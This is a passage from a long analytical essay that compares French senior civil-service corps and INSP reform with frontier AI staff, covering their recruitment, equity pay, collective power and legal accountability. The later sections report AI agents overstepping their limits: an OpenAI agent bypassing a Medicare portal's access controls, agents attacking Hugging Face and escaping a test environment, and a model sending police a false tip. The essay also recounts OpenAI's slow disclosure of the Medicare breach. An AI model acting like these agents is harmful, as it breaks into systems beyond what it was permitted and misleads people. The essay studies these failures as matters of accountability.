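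- Neither sex could make up more than two thirds of recruits.

The last rule would have guaranteed women five places in a Corps des Mines intake of 15, where they have usually had fewer than three.

However, the report would have kept all of Polytechnique's reserved places, so the school's graduates would have remained the majority of young recruits. Managers would have interviewed these students instead of letting them choose a corps by rank. Marion Guillou, one of the report's three authors, was a Polytechnique graduate and a Ponts engineer.

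The government kept the four corps separate, and Polytechnique kept its dominant position. It is much less clear how far the government has carried out the other proposals. In 2023 Sagot described students still choosing their corps by rank, and the Mines still promises applicants that it will manage their careers personally.

### Who gets in now

INSP's *Bilan 2022*, a review of the institute's first four years, reports that applications rose by 63.5%, from 1,956 in 2022 to 3,198 in 2025. But the 2025 figure includes 367 applications for a new track for future diplomats, and without them the increase was about 45%. Across the whole civil service, external competitions had 4.9 candidates for each successful one in 2024, compared with more than 12 in 2011, according to Journal du Net's *La DGAFP présente trois scénarios de réforme pour la fonction publique* (2026).

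The number of places has hardly changed. Fondation iFRAP, a free-market think tank, gives 90 places for 2022, and digiSchool's *Concours INSP* gives 80 in the general track for 2026, with 2,970 people registered, or about 37 per place, up from 22. The number of graduates has varied more, because INSP lengthened its course to two years and changed its calendar. According to CGT Finances, the class of January 2026 had 88 members, and two classes of 61 are due to take up posts in January and September 2027.

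Half of the students who entered the general track in September 2025 were women, a first for ENA or INSP, compared with about a third in ENA's last two decades. INSP reports that 32.3% of the new class had received means-tested grants and that 63.1% had finished school in the regions. These figures are encouraging, but the class has only about sixty students, so each student changes a percentage by more than one and a half points. French student grants reach well into the middle class, so the share of grant recipients is weak evidence of working-class recruitment.

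INSP helps run three preparatory classes for grant holders and unemployed people, with free accommodation and a €4,000 bursary. Applications for these classes rose from 325 in 2021 to 589 in 2025. More than half of the students pass a competition for management posts, compared with 29% in similar classes elsewhere. However, many of those posts are less senior than the ones INSP leads to.

INSP also dropped the technical questions from its entrance orals, which now assess personality, motivation and how candidates work in a group. Bourdieu would have expected this to favour confident children from educated families. The share of grant holders shows no sign of that so far, but finding out would take a study like Parodi and colleagues'.

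The reform also promised training throughout officials' careers, so that less would depend on an examination taken in their early twenties. *Rapport sur la formation continue des cadres supérieurs de l'État* (Trupin, Amar and colleagues, April 2025) found that this part had largely failed. INSP's courses for serving officials had changed little since ENA's time, and INSP had spent the extra money intended for them on other activities. Several senior managers called such training the fifth wheel of the coach. The inspectors recommended giving INSP four years to improve and, if it failed, taking the work away from it.

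### A new name for the same elite

Some critics think INSP is ENA under another name. The government invited this criticism by speaking of the "transformation" of ENA and avoiding the word "abolition", as La Gazette des communes' *ENA, catégorie C* noted. Pochard calls INSP a partial double of ENA and doubts that an external competition with forty or fifty winners can ever produce a group that resembles the country's population.

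Other evidence points to continuity. The new director, Filippini, studied at Sciences Po, the École normale supérieure and ENA, and came to the job from the Cour des comptes. The government asked the inspectorates of finance, administration and social affairs, the three services whose corps it had closed, to assess INSP's training.

The government replies that the new students are more varied, and that officials must now prove themselves in practical work before they judge or inspect anyone. A draft decree that went to consultation in summer 2026, Premier ministre's *Décret modifiant le décret n° 2021-1550 du 1er décembre 2021*, would also give more places to serving officials by requiring the state to recruit at least as many administrators from among them as from INSP. This could change the corps more than any reform of the school's examinations, but many of these officials will be in their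 forties when they join and will have less time to reach the top.

### Greater dependence on ministers

Other critics fear that the reform makes officials too dependent on politicians. A finance inspector with a lifelong place in the corps could write a report that embarrassed a minister and still have a job, while an inspector on a fixed term needs someone to offer the next post. An Assemblée nationale report raises the related issue of conflicts of interest. It says that a career civil service recruited by competition had long protected France against them, and that closing corps and opening management posts to outsiders on contracts make the issue more urgent.

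CGT Finances, the union branch at the finance ministry, reports that bonus increases now depend largely on changing posts, and anyone who has spent more than six years in the same post is excluded. Other unions complained that they couldn't understand the criteria for promotion. The ministry admitted that it had trouble finding posts for people returning from outside. CGT Finances opposes much of the reform, but concedes that the ministry took great care of the senior managers affected.

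The union also says that about 30% of the ministry's senior managers are now on contracts. The Cour des comptes put the figure for the whole state at only 4%, so the two must define a senior post very differently, and the 30% is weak evidence that outsiders have taken over the top jobs.

Two proposals from 2026 would give ministers slightly more power. Under the draft decree, an administrator's own minister could impose the lightest disciplinary penalties and would only have to inform the civil service minister. As a partial counterweight, a college of administrators would debate a yearly review of disciplinary decisions. CFDT (2026), another union, says the decree strengthens the college's role.

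The second proposal, a clause in the Sénat's *Projet de loi portant diverses mesures urgentes de sécurisation du droit* (2026), concerns officials and former public managers who join the Cour des comptes for a single five-year term. The 2021 ordinance let the government appoint them only if the Cour's first president proposed them. The bill would again let the government choose them after only consulting the first president. The government presents this as a return to the earlier rule, which still applies at the Conseil d'État, but the change would weaken one of the reform's safeguards against political appointments.

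In reply to the general charge, the government says that the ordinance protects the independence of the inspectorates, especially that of their heads, and that rules for each type of post set out who can apply and how long appointments last. Pochard adds that officials who lose a post can return to a well-paid general corps, so their careers are far from precarious. He thinks the critics confuse a corps in the legal sense with a profession and its traditions. Finance inspectors had no legal corps before 1946, and their prestige was at least as great then. The Cour des comptes found in *La rémunération à la performance des agents de l’État* (2026) that managers do vary senior officials' bonuses, but within limits.

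Pochard is persuasive about prestige but less so about independence. A guaranteed salary protects officials from poverty, but ambitious ones may worry more about missing out on the next good post. The same concern arose in Japan's ministries after the prime minister's office took control of senior promotions in 2014. France has had no comparable scandal so far, but few inspectors have yet reached the end of a fixed term.

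The two criticisms are compatible, because the same families and schools could keep supplying most senior officials even if those officials became more dependent on ministers than their predecessors.

### How to tell whether power has moved

Repeating Poirmeur's count of directors and their deputies would give the best evidence. The new count would have to record where people served and studied, because the old corps titles will gradually disappear. If former finance inspectors still hold the same posts in the economic ministries, the network has survived without its legal status. The count would mean little before the late 2030s, because someone who left INSP in January 2026 at 26 will not normally be a candidate for director until about 40.

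Changes in how ministers find candidates should appear sooner. The reform moved work from the heads of corps to a new office under the prime minister, the Délégation interministérielle à l'encadrement supérieur de l'État (DIESE), which is supposed to follow senior officials individually and identify those ready for top posts. The corps have lost an important source of influence if ministers choose from DIESE's lists, but little has changed if ministers still call the head of the Inspection des finances first.

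Researchers could also look at which inspectors get good posts after their fixed term. If those who wrote critical reports get worse posts than equally experienced colleagues, the fear of political favour is justified. Researchers would need access to the unpublished reports.

The reform may also have shifted power within the elite, since the Corps des Mines keeps the advantages that its administrative rivals are losing. If more of its engineers come to run finance or economic policy departments, that would suggest they have gained from a reform aimed at ENA.

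The rules may change again before anyone can measure the 2021 reform's effects. On 19 October 2026 the civil service directorate published three long-term scenarios for the president who will take office in 2027. According to Journal du Net, one of them would replace all of the roughly 250 remaining corps with a few occupational groups, which could finally include the engineers.

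## How frontier AI staff compare in recruitment, careers and power

The French government could redesign much of its administrative elite by ordinance because the state employs those officials. Frontier AI staff work for private companies, which decide hiring, pay and dismissal. Even so, they resemble the older elites in some ways, especially in that few people have the most valuable skills and those people can easily find well-paid work elsewhere.

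### Who picks them

Managers and future colleagues choose new staff at frontier AI laboratories, based mostly on published research, code and technical interviews. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, compares the work to a scientist's and says it may require doctoral-level training. In July 2025 a list of 44 members of Meta's new "superintelligence" team leaked. According to the list, about three quarters had doctorates, half came from China and 40% had worked at OpenAI. The list's compiler was anonymous. The team was also unusually expensive, so staff at other laboratories may have different backgrounds.

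A doctorate doesn't entitle anyone to a post, and some leading researchers don't have one. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads research into how models work internally, has no university degree. The word "certified" in the definition of a technical elite therefore fits AI staff badly. Each company judges candidates for itself, and its rivals may disagree. A researcher whom OpenAI turns down can apply to Google DeepMind the next week, whereas Camille's rank at 23 kept her out of the Corps des Mines.

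Hiring at frontier AI companies is more forgiving than a concours but harder to inspect. Interviewers know the applicants' names and may have worked with them before. Companies don't publish their applicants' schools or parents' occupations, so outsiders can't tell whether these jobs pass down in families as places at the grandes écoles do.

Shared training is easier to see. Two of the three founders of Mistral, the leading French AI company, studied at Polytechnique and the third at the École normale supérieure. In the United States, a former employer is often the stronger tie. At least seven of the first 20 signatories listed on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* left OpenAI for another company. They are prominent people, not a random sample, but they know each other much as members of a corps do.

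The number of frontier AI staff depends on who is counted. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. That total includes sales and administrative staff. The Brookings article cites an unnamed technologist who said that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, a number that had since grown. The Corps des Mines, with about 900 members, falls between the two. But the corps keeps its intake small, while Anthropic increased its staff more than fivefold in 21 months.

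### The comparison in one table

| | Corps des Mines | Japanese career officials | Singapore's Administrative Service | Frontier AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks them | Examiners | Examiners, then ministries | Public Service Commission | Managers and colleagues |
| Proof of ability | Rank at school | Civil service examination | Scholarship and record at work | Research, code and interviews |
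| Numbers | 10 to 20 recruits a year | A few dozen recruits a year per ministry | A few hundred members | Thousands, with a much smaller core |
| Public office | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Job security | Grade for life | Secure until their fifties | Civil service post | Little, especially in the United States |
| Who finds the next post | The corps | The ministry | The government | The individual, with rival bidders |
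| Main material reward | Senior posts, then company pay | A second career | High salaries | Shares |
| Usual next step | A company, often with a return | A company or public body | A senior public post, sometimes the cabinet | Another AI company or a start-up |

AI staff differ most clearly from the other three groups in the row on public office. A mining engineer in a regional service can inspect a factory on behalf of the state, but an AI researcher has no legal authority over anyone outside the company. Any public power she has comes from what she helps to build.

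### What they control

That power can still be large, because technical staff make design choices that affect people who had no say in them. Suppose a team is setting a filter that refuses dangerous questions about computer security. In this invented example, the model receives ten million security questions a day, and a thousand come from people planning an attack. At one setting, the filter refuses 900 of the thousand, along with about 100,000 harmless questions. At a stricter setting, it refuses 990, along with about 500,000 harmless questions. The team has to decide whether refusing 90 more questions from attackers justifies refusing 400,000 more harmless ones.

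The setting looks like a technical detail but reflects a judgement about public safety, as the 250-day fuel cycle at Marcoule did. A chief executive can overrule the team, but only if someone explains what the setting does. Weber's official had the same advantage in knowledge over his minister. But an AI executive is often better placed than a minister, because several founders and chief scientists did this research themselves and can check the explanation.

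The Brookings article argues that staff have more power than their chief executives because the companies can't replace them quickly. It mentions pay packages of $5 million or more a year for outstanding researchers. Offers rose further that summer, when Meta offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. These offers are good evidence that a few people are very hard to replace, but not that the thousands of other staff are.

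Researchers also can't work without computers that only the company can pay for. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The Brookings article concedes that leaders control these budgets and that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. French reactor engineers depended on public money in the same way, but the CEA and EDF could each plan for years with little interference. An AI team can lose its computers at short notice if an executive prefers another project.

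AI may also make the skill less scarce. In September 2026 Anthropic's models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code, and its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The volume of code is a poor measure of useful work, and the company was still hiring fast. But if models also begin to choose the experiments, staff could lose their bargaining power within a few years, whereas the French corps kept theirs for two centuries.

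### Shares in place of a secure post

Unlike Hugo, the mining engineer, AI staff have no corps to go back to, but many now have enough money not to need one. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its employees held equity worth about $232 billion at the offer price, or $44 million each on average. The true average is probably lower, because former employees hold some of that equity.

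Holdings also vary widely around the average. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million, up to 2,800 held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. Another firm, Sacra, estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees held at least $1 million, but it counted only equity they already fully owned and assumed a lower share price. Both firms' figures come from models, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* points out that the company's filing does not show what any individual employee holds.

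Share pay ties employees to a company at first but later makes them less dependent on it. At the end of September, employees' options had paper gains of $119 billion, including $73 billion on options that had vested and could already be exercised. Most employees who resigned would presumably have lost their part of the other $46 billion. Those who stay could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's annual results. Someone with $10 million in shares could raise $4.5 million before tax within months if the price held. They might then find it easier to criticise their employer than a finance inspector on a fixed term does.

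These sums weaken one argument in the Brookings article, that staff have less incentive than leaders to maximise the company's stock value. That was plausible for many employees in early 2025. By late 2026 a junior engineer who had joined Anthropic early could lose millions of dollars if a safety delay cut the share price by a tenth. Some will accept the loss, but their interests are now closer to an investor's than to a salaried official's.

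### Where they go next

No office finds AI staff their next job. Recruiters from rival companies approach them directly, and those who want more control can start their own company. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) recounts that Anthropic began this way in 2021, when researchers led by Dario Amodei left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a newer company.

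SignalFire, a venture capital firm, published the best figures on these moves in 2025. It found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. SignalFire relied on online career profiles. Anthropic's share sale may since have changed employees' reasons for staying.

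Competition between employers gives AI staff a protection that no French or Japanese official has, because a researcher who quarrels with one company may become more attractive to another. But nobody defends AI staff as a group the way the Corps des Mines defended Guillaumat, and they have no common way to punish a colleague for careless work.

### Moves between AI companies and government

The best-known French case is Cédric O, who was minister for digital affairs until May 2022 and became a founding adviser to Mistral in 2023. According to French press reports, he paid €176 for shares that were worth about €23 million on paper by the end of that year. He argued publicly that strict European rules for models like Mistral's would hold Europe back, and the French government took a similar position in negotiations over those rules.

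The HATVP had already stopped him from joining the board of Atos, a technology company. But it had no past dealings between him and Mistral to review, because Mistral did not exist while he was a minister. He was useful to Mistral because he knew the people and the procedures. His case is weak evidence about technical elites, however, because he is a business school graduate who made his career in politics.

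The same is true of most senior people who have moved from government to American AI companies. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, sits on Anthropic's board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, but he had been a finance executive before that. The former British prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, and the former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI that December to work with governments.

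Specialists have moved between AI companies and government mainly through the government institutes that test AI models. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the American institute in 2024, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, went to Anthropic the following year. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British institute. Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, also joined it and later became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

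These specialists more closely resemble the French engineers who regulate an industry and also work in it. But a government salary is tiny compared with the equity they could earn at a company. Nobody publishes a count of their moves between government and companies like the one for the French corps, so it is impossible to tell from the named cases how common these moves are.

### The threat to leave OpenAI in November 2023

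On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later most of the staff signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal as a board member.

Altman was back as chief executive within five days of his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and two outsiders joined it. The staff did not get everything they asked for, since the fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and Altman did not immediately regain his board seat.

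The threat worked because OpenAI could not operate without its staff. Employees could also carry it out easily, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to everyone who left. Investors wanted Altman back too. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and many would have lost a lot of money if the deal had collapsed. They may also have admired Altman or distrusted the board's explanation, and it is impossible to tell from the letter which motive mattered most.

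The episode shows that AI staff acting together can defeat the people with the legal right to run their company. It is weaker evidence that they can defeat executives and investors, who were on the staff's side.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026

The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* worked for competing companies and made no threats. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said that AI companies believed they might soon automate AI research, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone while others pressed ahead.

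The letter appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later passed 1,200. The signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines. They were a small minority of these companies' staff, since Anthropic alone had thousands of employees. By contrast, nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the staff letter at their company in 2023.

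The letter came only partly from staff. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two nonprofit groups helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories also wanted different things. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools would not become excessive, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

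OpenAI and Anthropic supported the idea at once. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said the same day that companies might have to pace development. The letter's influence is hard to measure because he was also responding to an incident OpenAI had disclosed the week before, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

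It made it easier for companies to admit publicly that they might need to slow down, but competition still stops them from doing so alone. When Anthropic filed its prospectus three months later, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. AI staff can only ask an industry to act together, whereas a ministry can order it to, though even MITI struggled to do that with six steelmakers.

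### Whether staff or owners rule

*The Society of Algorithms* (2021), by the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade, describes a "coding elite" whose power comes from technical control over digital systems. It includes software developers, chief executives, investors and engineering professors, who often move between these roles. The concept fits Anthropic's founders well, since most of them were researchers before they became billionaires. It is less helpful for deciding who wins when an engineer and an investor disagree, because it puts both in the same elite.

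The historian Geoff Kabaservice offered a different comparison in 2026, to the American Eastern Establishment, a network of bankers, lawyers and officials that had great influence over US foreign policy in the mid-twentieth century. Many of them came from a few private schools and universities. AI staff resemble the Establishment more than a French corps in one respect, because the Establishment had no entrance examination or legal status and relied on personal ties. But men such as Henry Stimson, a New York lawyer who was twice secretary of war, gained much of their power by holding public office, which few AI researchers have done.

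The evidence on formal control best supports the view that owners rule. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders have a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of the seven can decide how to use it. They own only about 9% of the company, counting options, based on the shareholdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate trust of people with no financial stake chooses most of the board.

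Other employees together hold about 15% of the company's value. They also receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. According to thezvi, these votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares an employee has pledged to charity, and the employees and founders together can overrule the trust. Staff therefore have real but narrow power, which they can lose through other people's decisions. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the employees' Class E shares and the founders' special share disappear.

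In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, Gane and Burrows (2026) argue more broadly that AI has become infrastructure with a few private owners, and that the public finds it hard to challenge once governments depend on it. Their main example is the investor Peter Thiel. They trace ideas he shares with other investors and writers, but acknowledge that they have not shown that those ideas caused particular outcomes. The essay hardly discusses the people who build the models, so it can't show that those people lack power.

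The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explains how staff could lose whatever power they have. Owners of capital have always needed skilled people, which gave workers bargaining power. If AI could do most mental work, owners would no longer need them. Carvalho presents this as unlikely but catastrophic for society as a whole. AI researchers could be among the first affected, since their own companies are trying hardest to automate their work.

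For now, owners have the formal power and staff have the power to leave, which matters most when many leave at once. The Brookings article suggests making staff power more permanent through a staff representative on the board or a works council. Unlike these two episodes, an earlier one at Google shows what happens when staff oppose their own executives. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

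## Who can hold frontier AI staff to account

No law required Google to keep its promise about weapons, so the company could drop it. Some of AI companies' safety commitments are now legal duties, but nearly all of these duties apply to the companies rather than to the people who build their models.

Suppose Leila, an engineer at a frontier AI company, is testing an agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. She gives it too much freedom, and it breaks into a hospital's website. Many people could ask what went wrong, but few could make Leila answer, and fewer could punish her.

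### Her employer and its board

The company can read the records of the test, question everyone involved and, in nearly every American state, dismiss Leila without giving a reason. The board can dismiss the chief executive. But directors learn about the work mostly from the executives they supervise, and when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, staff and investors got the decision reversed.

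Employers also decide for themselves what counts as misconduct. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on one of its safety teams, for allegedly leaking information. He said the document he had shared contained nothing sensitive, and that he had annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the company's files.

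### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents from a company, test its models or appoint experts to test them, and order the company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. However, the Act largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover Leila's test.

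Three American states have passed laws on companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file disclosure statements from the same date, and its requirements for safety frameworks and audits start in 2028. California's reporting deadline in the table comes from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and its penalty comes from McGuireWoods (2025).

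| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | The Commission can test models | None required | None required | Yearly audit |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Some safety staff | None in this law | Some safety staff |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

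The company pays all of these penalties, not the engineer.

In each of the three states, a large developer must write its own safety framework and follow it. If the framework commits the company to testing whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, skipping a test breaks the law. But the company can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

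The duty to report incidents is narrow, despite the short deadlines. In New York and Illinois, most reportable incidents involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a company loses control of a model. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If Leila's agent only copied files, her company would probably have nothing to report. California's legislators limited some categories of reportable incident to actual harm before passing the law, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

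The maximum penalty for a first violation is small for these companies. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching its records for past incidents. The penalty would pay for about two days of this search.

Only each state's attorney general can sue under these laws, though injured people can still sue under ordinary law. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymous, combined information from them, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

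OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have wanted clear rules, but these rules also placed little burden on them.

### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026 the heads of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to *Власти США пошли в наступление* (2026), from the Russian news outlet MK.RU, they promised to let independent outsiders audit their models, but the accord has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

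In June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. In it he asked companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Like the Japanese firms that followed MITI's guidance, AI companies may keep these promises out of self-interest, to protect their government contracts or avoid stricter laws. But if one cancels its audit, nobody can take it to court for breaking the accord.

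### Regulators and courts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can get information that the state laws don't require companies to report. It opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October the FTC subpoenaed the two companies for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to seek testimony from senior executives.

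NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the FTC also expected to examine one of the industry's outside checks as part of the inquiry: METR, a research group that tests AI models independently.

It is less clear what the FTC can punish. Its authority covers unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers, but if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's website, the hospital may never have been the AI company's customer. When the FTC confirmed the inquiry, it did not say whether it had found any violations, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

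The FTC sometimes acts against individuals, but they are usually executives. After a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly, the FTC's January 2023 order bound both the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. Some of the order's security requirements would still apply to him if he moved to another company.

Criminal courts can punish less senior people. In 2022 an American jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of covering up a data breach while the FTC was investigating the company, and he received three years' probation. His crime was hiding the breach, so Leila would be at much greater legal risk if she deleted the records of her test than if she reported it. Hacking laws generally punish people who intended to get into a system, and she didn't intend to get into one.

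Civil cases can also reveal what individuals did. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law. If the case goes ahead, the states' lawyers can demand internal emails and question employees under oath, even if only the company ends up paying.

### Auditors, journalists and whistleblowers

From 2028, under the Illinois act, a company must give its auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The auditor will also assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. But the act gives the auditor no express right to question employees and no power to punish anyone. The company chooses and pays the auditor, although the payment can't depend on the audit's result and neither can have a financial interest in the other.

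Journalists can't demand documents from a private company, so they rely on employees who are willing to talk. California and Illinois forbid companies to silence or punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, but this protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices that a colleague has skipped a safety test may have to rely on older, more general whistleblower laws. The two states' provisions protect safety staff who tell the attorney general or a manager with authority to investigate, but not those who tell a reporter.

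### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia got around the access controls of a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system, and opened non-public files. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

The Australian authorities did not notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company had started looking for such incidents after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. But it did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, when it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws.

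If a 72-hour rule had covered this breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days before it did. The American state laws would probably not have helped, because nobody was hurt.

The government was slow too. Officials first saw OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it was sent, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. On 18 September the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Weber had complained about this preference for secrecy among officials, though McDonald may also have wanted time to secure the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he thought OpenAI had taken far too long to tell the government.

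An Australian parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The committee had no practical way to force someone in California to attend.

Kwon apologised and agreed that the government might never have found the breach without the email. He said OpenAI had first wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports him explaining that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and contacted other technical people. His explanation is believable, but it shows that the staff who chose whom to contact did not recognise that the breach was also a political matter.

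The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", while Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described its impact as relatively minor. Both judgements are reasonable, because the agent did little damage but the company took far too long to report the incident.

The committee therefore had information, questioned the company and gave a judgement, which are the first three stages of Bovens's scheme. The consequences were much weaker. OpenAI's reputation suffered, and Kwon said the company now monitored training in real time and would report incidents before it fully understood them. He said that in the week before the hearing, this monitoring had let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. Press reports of the hearing mention no fine and no disciplinary action by OpenAI against its employees. The government was still considering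 whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to make reporting compulsory, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They show hour by hour what officials in Canberra knew, but give only a few dates for events inside OpenAI. Payman had no similar way to obtain the company's messages.

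### Compared with officials

The people who run Medicare answer to more forums than Leila does. The Canberra Times' *New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates* reported in 2024 that David Hazlehurst, the new head of Services Australia, would face hours of questions from senators, who still wanted answers about robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. Senior officials can't send someone else to such hearings just to avoid unwelcome questions. Their superiors can also transfer, demote or dismiss them.

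In practice, few officials suffer these penalties. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct over robodebt, but it could not penalise those who had already left. French courts punished only a few people over contaminated blood and Crédit Lyonnais. The European Parliament has never passed a motion to censure the Commission.

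AI staff have no public disciplinary body of their own. Unlike doctors, they also have no licence to lose, so an engineer dismissed for carelessness can apply to a rival company the next day.

### Markets and owners

Weber thought companies would take mistakes more seriously than ministries would, because mistakes cost them money. OpenAI's behaviour after the breach gives this some support. It paid for the search of its records, and Kwon told the committee that it had also raised the share of its computing power used to make models behave as intended to a "low double-digit percentage". Its customers can switch to a competitor, whereas French haemophiliacs could not choose another national transfusion service.

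Rivals add to the pressure. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar breach in Australia. But Engadget reported the same month that Anthropic's models had tried to access government sites and that one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. If all the leading companies have such failures, customers may have no safer one to choose.

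Customers, like parliaments, need information to hold a company to account. Between 12 August and 10 September, only OpenAI knew about the breach, so no customer could punish the company for it. Customers also have less reason to leave when the harm falls on someone else, as it did here.

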